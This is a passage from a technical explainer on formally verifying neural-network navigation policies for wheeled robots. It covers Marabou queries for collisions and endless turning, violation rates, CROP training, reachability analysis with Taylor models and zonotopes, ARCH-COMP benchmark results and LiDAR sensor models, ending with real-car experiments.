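| Drives forward, obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Drives forward, obstacle to the front left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Drives forward, obstacle to the front right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
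| Turns right and left forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Turns left forever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Turns right forever | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Only 28 policies had no collision violations, and 24 of those were trained with PPO. Only two of the 28, both trained with PPO, also passed the loop queries. A success rate of 96 percent had not shown these differences.

The collision counts are, if anything, too low, because Marabou reported a violation only if "forward" scored higher than both turns by a set margin. Amir and colleagues chose this margin separately for each algorithm, at a value larger than 75 percent of the usual gaps between the best and second-best scores. This makes the algorithms comparable, since their scores have different scales, but it weakens the UNSAT answers. The robot always takes the highest-scoring action, so a policy that passed might still drive into an obstacle when "forward"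 leads by less than the margin. To certify a policy, the check would have to use a margin of zero or require "forward" to score clearly below the better turn.

Reinforce and PPO train policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities set by the network. Amir and colleagues verified deterministic versions, so their results would not apply to a robot that runs the random versions.

### Finding endless turns

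A loop involves several decisions, so the verifier has to know how each set of readings leads to the next. Without a map, it usually can't know this for a step forward, which changes every distance in a way that depends on the obstacles. Amir and colleagues therefore looked only at turns on the spot and set the robot's turning angle to 30°, the angle between its beams. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. The seven readings l₁ to l₇ become l₂ to l₈, and only l₈ is new. The distance to the goal stays the same and the angle to it changes by 30°. They call this a sliding window.

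The query for the two-step loop contains two copies of the network, linked by these equations. It is satisfied by readings for which the first copy outputs "right" and the second outputs "left". The left turn restores the original readings, so the robot repeats the two turns forever. The query for a full circle links twelve copies, with 384 ReLUs in total. The sliding window keeps this query manageable because the 84 LiDAR distances measured during a full turn come from only twelve directions.

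Most one-step queries finished in seconds and most two-step queries in minutes. The twelve-step queries usually took a few hours, and about 450 of the 1,560 reached the 12-hour limit without an answer. More than half of the twelve-step DDQN queries reached that limit, so the last two rows of the table probably omit some loops. The standard format for queries, VNN-LIB, could not express several runs of the same network until version 2.0, released in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that most competing tools could already handle most benchmarks in the new format.

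Some policies satisfied a property early in training but later lost it. With DDQN, there were 21 cases in which an earlier version of a policy did not turn in endless circles but a later one did, compared with 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. A proof therefore covers only the exact weights checked, and an engineer who continues training has to repeat the verification.

### Cheaper searches and real robots

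A gradient attack searches for counterexamples much faster. It starts from one reading and repeatedly makes small shifts to the inputs in the direction that most favours the wrong action. Amir and colleagues ran such an attack on all the collision queries, with 40 shifts from the centre of each input range and the same margin as before. It found 1,421 violations, while Marabou found 2,126. The shortfall was largest for DDQN, where the attack found 405 of 765.

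Attacks from several starting points would probably have found more violations, so the comparison somewhat overstates the verifier's advantage. But attacks can also miss violations on other networks. At VNN-COMP 2026, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with a similar attack, found 38 of the 47 counterexamples for ACAS Xu.

Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical TurtleBot and confirmed that the ones the verifier had flagged misbehaved. They summarize these runs in a short video. The runs show that the violations are not just artefacts of the simulator, but they don't show how often a robot would commit them in daily use.

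Verification can also help choose between policies that pass. Amir and colleagues used it to find the distance to an obstacle straight ahead below which a policy never drives forward. They found this distance to within one centimetre by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about seven queries. It was about 0.42 m for one of the two surviving policies and 0.88 m for the other. The policy with the larger distance is likely to take longer routes and may fail to reach a goal near a wall, so the other is the better choice.

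### Measuring how much of the region is unsafe

A SAT answer does not show what share of readings the network fails on. If the constant in the toy network were −0.05 instead of −0.25, y would equal 0.15 − d, and the robot would drive forward at every distance below 0.15 m, which is half the range. With a constant of −0.099, it would do so only below 0.101 m, which is 1 percent of the range. A verifier would answer SAT in both cases.

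Corsi and colleagues compute a violation rate, the share of the input region in which the network breaks the property being checked. Their program splits the region until the network either satisfies or violates the property throughout each piece, then adds up the sizes of the violating pieces. Computing the exact rate is at least as hard as an ordinary verification query, since a rate above zero implies a counterexample. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists four methods that map the unsafe inputs of single decisions, only one of which is both sound and complete.

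Corsi and colleagues sped up the check by replacing the guaranteed bounds for each piece with the highest and lowest outputs at a few random points (20 in their comparison of bounds). On three ACAS Xu properties, the resulting safe rates differed from Neurify's by less than one percentage point, and the program ran five to six times as fast on average. But sampled bounds are usually too narrow, because the true extremes lie between the points. Twenty random points have an 82 percent chance of missing an unsafe strip that fills 1 percent of a piece.

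With enough random samples, a tester can put an upper limit on how much of the region is unsafe. If a fraction p is unsafe, the chance that n random readings are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1 percent and n = 4,603, that chance is just under 1 percent, so a tester who finds no violation in 4,603 readings can say with 99 percent confidence that less than 0.1 percent of the region is unsafe.

Marzari and colleagues apply a related argument inside the network. Their method, PT-LiRPA, estimates the range of each ReLU from samples and then computes linear bounds from these narrower ranges. On image classifiers, it certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could. The tradeoff is that the guarantee holds with a stated confidence of at least 99 percent rather than with certainty.

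None of these rates is the probability of a collision because, as Corsi and colleagues point out, the readings in a region are not equally likely to occur in operation. An unsafe 0.1 percent of the readings might correspond to a thin post that the robot never encounters, or to the corner of a desk that it passes every day.

### Training on the violations

Engineers can also use violations to improve a policy. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) presents CROP, a method that generates properties during training. Whenever the simulated robot collides, CROP takes the readings from just before the collision, puts a small interval around each, and adds a property that forbids the network from repeating the same action within those intervals. It merges similar properties, tests the network on 10,000 random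 readings, and subtracts the share of violations from the reward.

The experiments compared CROP with a penalty for each collision, a penalty based on hand-written properties, and a learning algorithm that keeps collisions below a set limit. All four used PPO and a network that took 21 laser readings as input, had two layers of 64 ReLUs, and chose among six actions. After training, a formal verifier computed violation rates for five hand-written properties. The table gives the sum of the five rates, in percent, and the mean number of collisions in an environment where none of the policies had trained.

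| Training method | Violations, fixed obstacles | Violations, moving obstacles | Collisions in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.74 | 1.66 | 1.8 |
| Penalty from hand-written properties | 1.89 | 1.83 | 84.9 |
| Limit on collisions | 2.22 | 2.03 | 2.1 |
| Penalty for each collision | 2.58 | 2.17 | 2.4 |

CROP did best overall, but its lead over the hand-written properties in the verified rates is small compared with the variation between the ten training runs. The hand-written version had lower rates on the two properties about turning left and right. CROP reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, so a policy trained with it still needs verification. A shield, which replaces dangerous commands while the robot drives, can use the remaining unsafe regions to determine where to intervene.

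The policies trained on hand-written properties had the second-lowest violation rates, yet they collided about 35 times as often in the new environment as those trained with a simple collision penalty. Episodes continue after a collision, so a robot stuck against an obstacle can add many collisions to the count. Even so, a low violation rate on five properties did not predict safe driving.

### Impossible readings and the next step

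The preconditions treat the inputs as independent, so they include combinations that are unlikely in a building, such as a different distance in every direction with no wall in sight. A policy might fail the check on a reading it will never receive. Amir and colleagues argue, however, that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles, and therefore any sensor reading.

The robot's seven beams fan out from one point and never cross, so seven thin posts at the right distances can produce any combination of readings. Such arrangements may be rare, though, since the 752 policies with collision violations had all done well in training. One possible failure is a good reason to prefer another candidate if the policy must work in any building, but the same failure may not matter if the robot only drives in one warehouse.

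The argument is weaker for sensors with more measurements. If neighbouring readings from a LiDAR with hundreds of beams alternate between 0.2 and 1 m, the robot would have to be surrounded by very thin, closely spaced obstacles. Most combinations of camera pixels do not show any scene. An engineer can exclude some unrealistic readings by narrowing the precondition. For example, one property in the CROP paper, for a robot with five beams, requires the two beams next to the front one to detect an obstacle too, which describes a wide obstacle rather than a post. But a narrower precondition also leaves more real situations unchecked.

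Amir and colleagues' collision queries already have such a gap. When the robot faces a flat wall 15 cm away, the beams on either side of the front one measure 17.3 cm. The query for an obstacle straight ahead requires both of these beams to measure at least 20 cm, and the other two queries require at least one of them to, so none of the three covers this wall. They do not cover a wall 20 cm away either, because the front reading is then above 18.5 cm. A policy could pass all three checks and still move the robot forward from 20 cm to 15 cm, and then into the wall.

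A better-chosen property would close this gap. Suppose a verifier proves that the network never drives forward when the front beam measures less than 18.5 cm, whatever the other beams measure. At 18.5 cm or more, a 5 cm step leaves the robot at least 13.5 cm from the wall, without touching it. At shorter distances, the robot only turns. Although the proof covers only single decisions, it guarantees that the robot won't hit a wall straight ahead for as long as it drives. The distance condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved for robots with speed and braking works the same way.

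This still depends on a beam hitting the obstacle, and even at 18.5 cm, neighbouring beams are almost 10 cm apart, so a chair leg fits between them. The property also doesn't show that the robot ever reaches its goal. To check whether the robot avoids collisions or reaches its goal, the verifier has to track it through its forward steps, which requires the obstacles' positions.

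## Proving whole journeys safe when the robot's position is known

Given a map of the obstacles, a verifier can compute all the states the robot can be in at each moment, from one command to the next, until it reaches the goal. These states form the reachable set, and engineers call the method reachability analysis. The simplest version assumes that the network receives the robot's exact position, heading and speed instead of LiDAR readings.

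### One control period at a time

The verifier follows a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with a box, which gives a range for each position coordinate, the heading and the speed.
2. Bound the network's command over the whole box, using the same bound propagation as for single decisions.
3. Apply the motion model for one control period to every state in the box, combined with every command within the bounds, and enclose the results in a new set.
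4. Check that the robot's outline touches no obstacle in any of these states, at any moment of the period.
5. If all the states at the end of the period lie inside the goal region, the proof is complete. Otherwise, take them as the new starting set and return to step 2.

Step 4 has to cover the time between commands. A robot that drives at 0.5 m/s and gets a new command every 0.2 s travels 10 cm between commands and could hit a thin post on the way.

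The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how a tool built for single decisions can do steps 2 and 3 together, by treating the network and the motion equations as one large computation and bounding the next state directly.

The computed sets are over-approximations, so an overlap with an obstacle only gives the answer "unknown". CORA, a verification toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, therefore simulates some random runs first. If one breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error limits, because ordinary simulation is only approximate.

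The test in step 5 is stricter than the reach-avoid property because it requires all runs to be in the goal region at the same moment. If the fastest runs leave the region before the slowest ones enter it, the test fails even though every run reaches the goal.

### Why the sets swell

Some of the growth reflects a real spread in where the robot can end up. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor at 0.3 m/s, starting within 0.05 m of the centre line with a heading error of up to 0.1 radian (5.7°). If it never corrects its heading, it drifts sideways by up to 0.15 m in 5 s, and the band of possible positions widens from ±0.05 m to ±0.20 m. A better verifier can't narrow this band, because the robot can reach its edges.

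A policy normally steers back, but a crude verifier can miss this. Let y be the distance from the centre line and θ the heading error, both positive to the left. Suppose that every 0.2 s the network sets the turning rate to

ω = −y − 2θ

After one step from the starting box, the heading error is θ + 0.2(−y − 2θ), or 0.6θ − 0.2y, which stays within ±0.07 radians. A verifier that keeps only the limits on ω, −0.25 and 0.25 radians per second, computes a looser bound of ±0.15 radians, because it lets any heading change by up to 0.05 radians in either direction. It therefore combines states with commands that the network never gives in those states. For example, a robot that points 0.1 radians to the left always turns right, but the verifier also allows it to turn left.

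The table shows the limits after one second, or five commands, with sin θ approximated by θ.

| What the verifier keeps | Distance from centre line | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the limits on each command | ±0.143 m | ±0.68 rad |
| The formula for each command, but a new box after every period | ±0.063 m | ±0.035 rad |
| Formulas in terms of the starting state throughout | ±0.056 m | ±0.026 rad |

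With the first method, the computed heading error is almost seven times that of a robot that does not steer. The second method is much better, but the corners of each new box contain combinations of y and θ that no run produces, and the calculation for the next period starts from those combinations too. Engineers call this loss of precision the wrapping effect.

### Keeping formulas instead of boxes

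The formulas in the last row are exact only because the example is linear. For a real network and real motion equations, the verifier also has to track the approximation error. A Taylor model does this by pairing a polynomial in the starting state with an interval that always contains the polynomial's error.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) passes a Taylor model through the network layer by layer. A Taylor expansion needs a smooth function, but a ReLU has a kink at zero, so POLAR uses a different polynomial when the ReLU's input range includes zero. For inputs x between −1 and 1, for example, the parabola (x + 1)²/4 is between 0 and 0.25 above the ReLU, so lowering it by 0.125 gives an error of at most ±0.125. The best straight line would have an error of up to ±0.25.

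The verifier then holds the command fixed and approximates the robot's motion over a short time with another polynomial. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how to bound the approximation error. The tool guesses an error interval, inserts the polynomial and the interval into the motion equations, and integrates. If the resulting error fits inside the guess, the guess is a valid bound; otherwise, the tool enlarges the guess and tries again.

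The error intervals can also suffer from wrapping, so POLAR postpones boxing them as they pass through the layers. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, only the version with both this feature and the special polynomials completed all 50 control periods at the widest starting range, ±0.4. It took 1,271 s, compared with 270 s for a range of ±0.05.

Zonotopes reduce wrapping in a different way. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre c and adding vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Suppose uncertainty about the robot's speed has stretched its possible positions into a strip 1 m long and 0.1 m wide, at 45° to the axes. The smallest box around the strip is 0.78 m on each side and has six times its area, whereas a zonotope with two generators matches the strip exactly. Rotating or stretching a zonotope adds no error,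 because it only requires multiplying the centre and generators by a matrix.

Each ReLU that may be active or inactive adds a generator to the zonotope for its approximation error. A network with 128 ReLUs could add 3,840 generators in 30 control periods, so tools have to merge generators, which loses some precision. Zonotopes also can't represent curved sets, but the polynomial zonotopes used by CORA can.

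### Splitting the starting set

If the sets still grow too large, the verifier can split the starting box into pieces and prove each one safe separately. Networks and motion equations are closer to linear over a small piece, so the errors shrink. The pieces are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel. In a test by Shen and Chou on a graphics card, splitting the box into eight pieces reduced the volume of the reachable sets from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the computing time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

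As with single decisions, splitting each additional variable multiplies the number of pieces. Tools therefore split only the variables that matter most, and identifying those often takes some trial and error.

### Working backwards from the obstacle

When some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a box or zonotope that contains both groups also contains the obstacle between them, so it can't be used to prove the runs safe. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this by starting from the obstacle. They compute the states from which the policy drives the robot into the obstacle in one period, then the states that lead to those, and so on. If none of these sets touches the starting box, no run from that box hits the obstacle within the periods covered.

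A ReLU that outputs zero could have had any negative input, so a network can't simply be run in reverse. Rober and colleagues therefore first find all states from which some permitted command would lead to the obstacle, using only the motion model and the command limits. They then bound the network's commands over those states by analyzing it in the forward direction, and discard states from which no command within the bounds reaches the obstacle.

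To rule out collisions, the computed backward set must include every dangerous state, even if it also includes some safe ones. To prove arrival, the verifier works backwards from the goal and may leave out some states that reach it, but the policy must reach the goal from every state in the set. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining forward and backward computation. For a journey of 30 periods, the verifier could compute 15 forwards from the start and 15 backwards from the goal and the obstacle, so that each set has less time to grow. The paper gives no measurements yet.

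If a policy's commands change continuously with the state and runs from one starting box pass an obstacle on both sides, no verifier can prove that every run avoids the obstacle and is in the goal at the deadline. Neighbouring starting points lead to neighbouring paths, and a path on the left can't shift gradually to the right without crossing the obstacle. Some run in between must hit the obstacle or fail to be in the goal at the deadline. Backward analysis may still prove that no run collides, for instance if the runs in between stop in front of the obstacle.

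### The navigation benchmark

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools each year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for neural network controllers, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a small version of a wheeled robot's task. It uses the unicycle model, with speed as a fourth state variable beside position and heading. Every 0.2 s, the network receives all four variables and sets the turning rate and the acceleration, each between −1 and 1. If lengths are in metres, the robot starts at rest in a 0.2 m square centred on (3, 3), facing along the x-axis. After 6 s, or 30 commands, it must be in a one-metre square around the origin. Until then, it must stay out of the square from 1 to 2 m in both x and y, which lies directly between start and goal.

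The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. The first comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second from training on sets of states. All tools ran on the same server.

| Tool | Ordinary controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
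| immrax | Not verified | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CROWN-Reach, which combines bound propagation for the network with Taylor models for the motion, had to cut the ordinary controller's starting square into pieces of 5 by 12.5 mm. For the second controller, pieces of 4 by 4 cm were small enough.

These times are for one small square, and covering a 20 m² room would take 500 of them. If each took as long as this one, CROWN-Reach would need almost 19 hours for the ordinary controller, and CORA would need about 19 minutes for the set-trained one. The proof would still cover only robots that start at rest and face one exact direction.

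The requirement treats the robot as a point, so a user would have to inflate the obstacle by the robot's outline. It also places no limit on the final speed, so the robot may cross the goal without stopping.

### Training on whole sets

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) developed the second controller's training method in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It extends a standard algorithm that trains two networks together, the policy and a critic that estimates how much reward a command will eventually bring. The standard algorithm adjusts the policy towards commands that the critic rates more highly.

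The set-based version replaces each training state with a small box around it and passes the box through the policy as a zonotope, which produces a set of commands. Training adjusts the centre of this set in the usual way but also penalizes its width, which makes the commands for nearby states more similar.

This helps because errors in a reachability proof compound. A wide set of possible commands spreads out the robot's possible states, and the wider set of states loosens the next bounds on the network. If the network's output changes less when its input changes slightly, the sets stay smaller at every step.

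A policy that gave the same command everywhere would have a command set of zero width, but it would never correct an error. The robot in the corridor stays near the centre line because its command depends on y and θ. Training therefore has to balance the penalty against the reward. Wendl and colleagues found that a quadrotor policy trained to keep its command sets small was the most robust, but moved more slowly and reached its goal later.

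Across the benchmarks, set-trained policies could be verified with state errors up to nine times as large as policies trained by other methods could tolerate. Training on individual worst-case inputs, a common alternative, did not improve guaranteed performance over ordinary training. On the navigation task, the faster of the two set-based variants increased the time for ten rounds of training from 2.4 s to 4.4 s.

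The advantage of set-based training also holds outside CORA, the tool in which Wendl and colleagues implemented it. NNV, an older tool, verified their set-trained navigation controller in 32 minutes but could not verify the ordinary one. As with CROP, the network must still be verified after training.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies a related idea by training the network to move the robot from one backward set to the next, but its guarantee for the finished controller is only statistical.

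### The unicycle benchmark

A second ARCH-COMP benchmark uses the same motion model without an obstacle. The robot starts at 1.5 m/s, somewhere in a square 5 cm on each side, about 10.5 m from the goal. Its initial heading and speed are each known to within 0.01. Within 10 s, it must reach a region that limits its position, its heading (to ±0.06 radians) and its speed (to ±0.3 m/s). A small unknown error affects its acceleration. The network has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and was trained to imitate a conventional controller.

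JuliaReach verified it in 7.1 s, CORA in 8.0 s and CROWN-Reach in 10.5 s. JuliaReach split the starting box into 21 pieces and had to evaluate the last set at exactly 10 s, because the runs reach the goal only at the end. It also treated the unknown acceleration error as constant during each run, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during a run.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a newer verifier, CLIPPER, on a version of the 2025 edition of these benchmarks in which time advances in steps. CLIPPER links copies of the network and the motion model into one large calculation, and can split the set of states midway through a journey as well as at the start. With the same number of pieces, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks.

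CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, more than any other tool, but CORA was faster on the wheeled robots. On the unicycle, CORA took 13 s and CLIPPER took 79 s. On the two navigation controllers, CORA took 265 s and 7 s, while CLIPPER took 865 s and 106 s. Akinwande and colleagues think CLIPPER was likely slower because of wrapping, since it describes each reachable set as a box.

### Sampled or continuous control

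The robot holds each command until the next control period, but the verifier immrax models the network as updating its command continuously. This difference can change whether a requirement holds.

Suppose a robot corrects its heading with the rule ω = −2θ, but updates the command only once per second. If its heading is 0.1 radians too far left, it turns right at 0.2 radians per second for one second and ends up 0.1 radians too far right. It then swings back and forth forever. With continuous updates, the same rule would reduce the error to 0.014 radians in the first second, so a proof that assumes continuous updates would not apply to this robot. Updating the command every 0.2 seconds would stop the swinging, so the verifier has to take the control period into account.

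The tools in ARCH-COMP 2026 disagreed most clearly about a pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum's angle stays within the required range between 0.5 and 1 s. immrax, with the controller updating continuously, found a run that had not entered the range by 0.5 s.

Simplifying the motion can also change the verification result. The stepped version used to test CLIPPER assumes that the state changes at a constant rate during each step, and the pendulum also violates its requirement in that version. Akinwande and colleagues warn that results for continuous time do not automatically carry over to the stepped version. For a wheeled robot, the verifier should model continuous motion under commands that change in steps.

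### What the benchmarks leave out

The navigation benchmark has one fixed obstacle. Each additional obstacle requires only one more overlap check per set, but it leaves less room for the sets to grow. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) includes an example with a ground vehicle and two obstacles, over 2 s.

Moving obstacles are harder to verify against. In 6 s, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can reach any point within 9 m, which would cover the whole benchmark. The robot can avoid the pedestrian only by reacting, so the pedestrian's position must be one of the network's inputs and part of the state. Each pedestrian then adds at least two variables to every set.

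Recent tools can handle many more variables than these benchmarks contain. Shen and Chou took about 0.2 s to compute reachable sets for six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. Along the position axes, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs, but these runs lasted only 2 s. In a separate test of a learned quadrotor controller over longer journeys, 42 percent of the computed sets became infinitely large, and splitting reduced this to 24 percent.

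Frequent commands also make verification harder. The competition's cart-and-pole benchmark needs 500 commands in 10 s, and only CORA reported a proof, after shrinking each side of the starting box to 40 percent of its length. A delivery robot that issues ten commands a second would reach 500 in 50 seconds.

None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons. Huang and colleagues found that POLAR's running time grew only moderately with network size, but they tested this with a small box of starting states. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that reachable sets become looser as networks grow. Its method verifies a network that tracks a planned path, rather than the planner. The paper gives a proof for a unicycle following a 100-step path past an obstacle.

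The navigation and unicycle controllers also output continuous commands. A policy that instead picks "forward", "left" or "right", like the one Amir and colleagues studied, may choose different actions in different parts of a box. The verifier then has to follow each action separately, and the number of branches can triple with every command.

Finally, the benchmarks include no sensor, and small errors in the state can make an ordinarily trained policy hit the obstacle, as Wendl and colleagues show on the navigation task. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) allows for errors in what the robot observes, but uses POLAR to bound only the resulting commands, not the robot's positions over a whole journey. With LiDAR, the inputs also depend on every surface around the robot, so the verifier must bound the distances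 measured from all positions and headings in the box before it can bound the command.

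## Including the LiDAR or camera in the proof

To verify a policy that steers by LiDAR, the closed-loop model must also include a function that gives the readings the sensor would return from each position and heading. Unlike the motion model, which depends only on the robot, this function also depends on the room, so a proof for one floor plan doesn't apply to another, and moving a cupboard can invalidate the proof.

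### The reading of one beam

Suppose the robot is at a distance d from a long straight wall, measured at a right angle to the wall, and a beam leaves at an angle φ from that perpendicular. The perpendicular, the beam and the wall form a right-angled triangle with the beam as its longest side, so the LiDAR measures

r = d / cos φ

The angle φ is the robot's heading plus the beam's mounting angle, minus the direction of the perpendicular. In the opening example, the robot was 0.95 m from the box after one cycle and had turned 5.7°, so its front beam measured 0.95/cos 5.7°, or 0.955 m.

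Near 90°, the cosine is close to zero, so a small change in heading changes the reading a lot. The table shows this for a wall 1 m away.

| Angle from the perpendicular | Reading | Spread if the heading is uncertain by ±1° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 m | 0.2 mm |
| 60° | 2.00 m | 12 cm |
| 75° | 3.86 m | 51 cm |

An error in position also produces a larger error in the reading. At 75°, an error of 1 cm in d changes the reading by almost 4 cm. Beams that point along a hallway are nearly parallel to its walls, so a verifier that starts from a box of positions and headings gets wide ranges for their readings, and therefore loose bounds on the command.

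### Corners multiply the cases

The formula holds only while the beam hits the same wall. When a beam sweeps across the corner of a room, the formula needs the other wall's d and φ, but the reading changes without a jump. The reading does jump at a corner that juts out, such as the inner corner of a hallway turn. A beam that just touches that corner might give a reading of 1 m, while one that just misses it continues to the far wall and gives 3 m.

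If the box of states includes both situations, the verifier can either allow every reading from 1 to 3 m, which is often too loose, or follow the two cases separately. With k undecided beams there are up to 2ᵏ cases, so ten beams give up to 1,024. Many of these cannot occur, because all beams on one side of the corner hit one wall and all beams on the other side hit the other. For a single corner that leaves k + 1 cases, but each can split again after the next command.

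*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) uses a LiDAR whose full scan has 1,081 beams, a quarter of a degree apart. If the direction of a corner varies by 5° across the box, about 20 of these beams could fall on either side of it. With 21 beams spread over 230°, at most one beam could.

### Dividing the floor into cells

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, avoided the varying cosine by assuming that the LiDAR always faces the same way. The angle φ between a given beam and a given wall is then constant, and the reading is simply d divided by a fixed number. As long as each beam keeps hitting the same wall, all the readings are affine functions of the robot's position, which means linear functions plus a constant. The method has four steps:

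1. From every obstacle corner, draw a line in the direction opposite to each beam until it hits something. A beam can switch from one wall to another only when the robot crosses one of these lines, so they divide the floor into cells with affine readings.
2. Divide the other state variables, such as speed, into small ranges. Each combination of a cell and these ranges becomes a node in a graph.
3. For each pair of nodes, check whether the network could move the robot from one to the other in a single time step. Draw an arrow unless the solver proves that this is impossible.
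4. Mark every node that touches an obstacle, then every node with an arrow to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes. Any start in an unmarked node is safe.

In the third step, a logic solver chooses which ReLUs to treat as active, and convex optimization checks whether that choice is consistent with the network's weights, the beam formulas and the motion model. If it isn't, the solver extracts the few conditions that conflict and uses them to rule out other choices.

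The marking continues until nothing changes, so the result has no time limit, unlike the backward sets in the previous section. But Sun and colleagues define safety only at the time steps, not between them.

The method also requires the robot's motion to be linear in its state and commands, or convertible to that form through feedback. The requirement that the LiDAR keep a fixed heading is harder to meet. Sun and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that keeps its heading constant, but a TurtleBot's LiDAR turns whenever the robot steers.

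Dividing the floor into cells is fast. It took 0.015 s with 8 obstacle corners and 8 beams (111 cells), and 87 s with 12 corners and 298 beams (142,487 cells). Analyzing the network takes much longer. For one cell and a network of 32 neurons, the solver took 2.8 s to find that only 11 of the 4.3 billion ReLU combinations could occur. For a network with 62 neurons in three layers, the same analysis of one cell took three and a half hours. After this analysis, checking a single arrow took between 0.1 s and about three minutes. Without it, most checks reached the one-hour limit.

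A graph with 142,487 nodes has about 20 billion pairs, so the program first tests groups of neighbouring cells together and tests cells individually only if the group test fails. Sun and colleagues timed these stages separately and did not report a safe set for a complete room.

### A racing car in a hallway

Ivanov and colleagues allowed the sensor to turn with the vehicle. Their one-tenth-scale racing car drives through hallways joined by right-angle turns. Its network receives only LiDAR distances of up to 5 m and sets the steering angle ten times a second. The throttle is constant, so the car can't brake for an obstacle, and its top speed is about 2.4 m/s.

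The car starts anywhere within a 20 cm range across the middle of a hallway and drives for 7 s, which takes it through the first turn and about halfway down the next hallway. It must never come within 0.3 m of a wall. The requirement covers only safety, since the car has no goal to reach.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, the only tool in which they could express the beam formulas. It rewrites the network in a form that a reachability program based on Taylor models can process together with the car's motion. Near a turn, each beam can hit any of four walls, and Verisig selects the formula by comparing the beam's direction with the directions of the two corners.

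The 20 cm range was split into 40 pieces of 0.5 cm to keep the sets small, and into narrower pieces if the proof failed. All the networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

| Beams | Networks | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 7 |
| 41 | 2 | 1, except for 2 of its 100 pieces |
| 61 | 2 | 0 |

The proof could include only about 40 of the LiDAR's 1,081 beams, and even then it was incomplete because two pieces were unfinished after 24 hours. With 41 beams, the 98 finished pieces took an average of 3.3 hours each, or almost two weeks of computing time in total, though many could run in parallel.

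Bounding the network's output took only 5 to 12 percent of the time, so a faster network verifier would have helped little. Most of the rest went into the car's motion and the LiDAR model, and Ivanov and colleagues considered the LiDAR model the harder part. Because the pieces were so narrow, the verifier had to follow only one to three cases per piece on average, but it had to check many pieces.

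Network size did not reliably predict how hard a network was to verify. Of the seven verified networks with 21 beams, the fastest to verify per piece had 128 neurons per layer, and the two slowest had 64. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a large network whose output changes smoothly can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

### The same networks on the real car

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. They tested each of the twelve 21-beam networks, trained with either DDPG or TD3, in ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified building.

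| Training algorithm | Networks verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 2 of 6 | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| TD3 | 5 of 6 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

With the surfaces covered, 91 percent of the runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues take this as a sign that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate without reflections and that the proofs correlate strongly with safe driving. But the networks without a proof drove safely in 45 of 50 runs, about the same rate as the verified networks, which did so in 64 of 70. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the model of the hallway than for a benefit from the proof.

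In the unmodified building, one of the two verified DDPG networks completed none of its ten runs, and the other completed two. The proofs were correct for their model, in which every LiDAR beam returns the true distance to the wall. But a shiny surface can deflect a beam, so that the LiDAR shows open space where the wall is.

In the scans that led to crashes, several beams near the turn were missing. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five beams around the turn in simulation, one of the verified DDPG networks stayed safe in only 24 percent of runs, while two verified TD3 networks stayed safe in 75 and 83 percent. The researchers could not train a network that handled such faults reliably.

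All seven of these networks passed verification, but those that needed smaller pieces for the proof completed a smaller share of their runs in the unmodified building. The five TD3 networks passed with pieces of 0.5 cm and completed 45 of 50 runs. The two DDPG networks needed pieces of 0.2 cm, which suggests that their commands were more sensitive to the readings, and they completed 2 of 20.

### Later work on the same car

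Later studies of this car made the sensor model more realistic but did not add beams. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) added random noise to each of 21 beams. Waite, Robey and colleagues also used 21 beams in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), but included the reflections in the proof.

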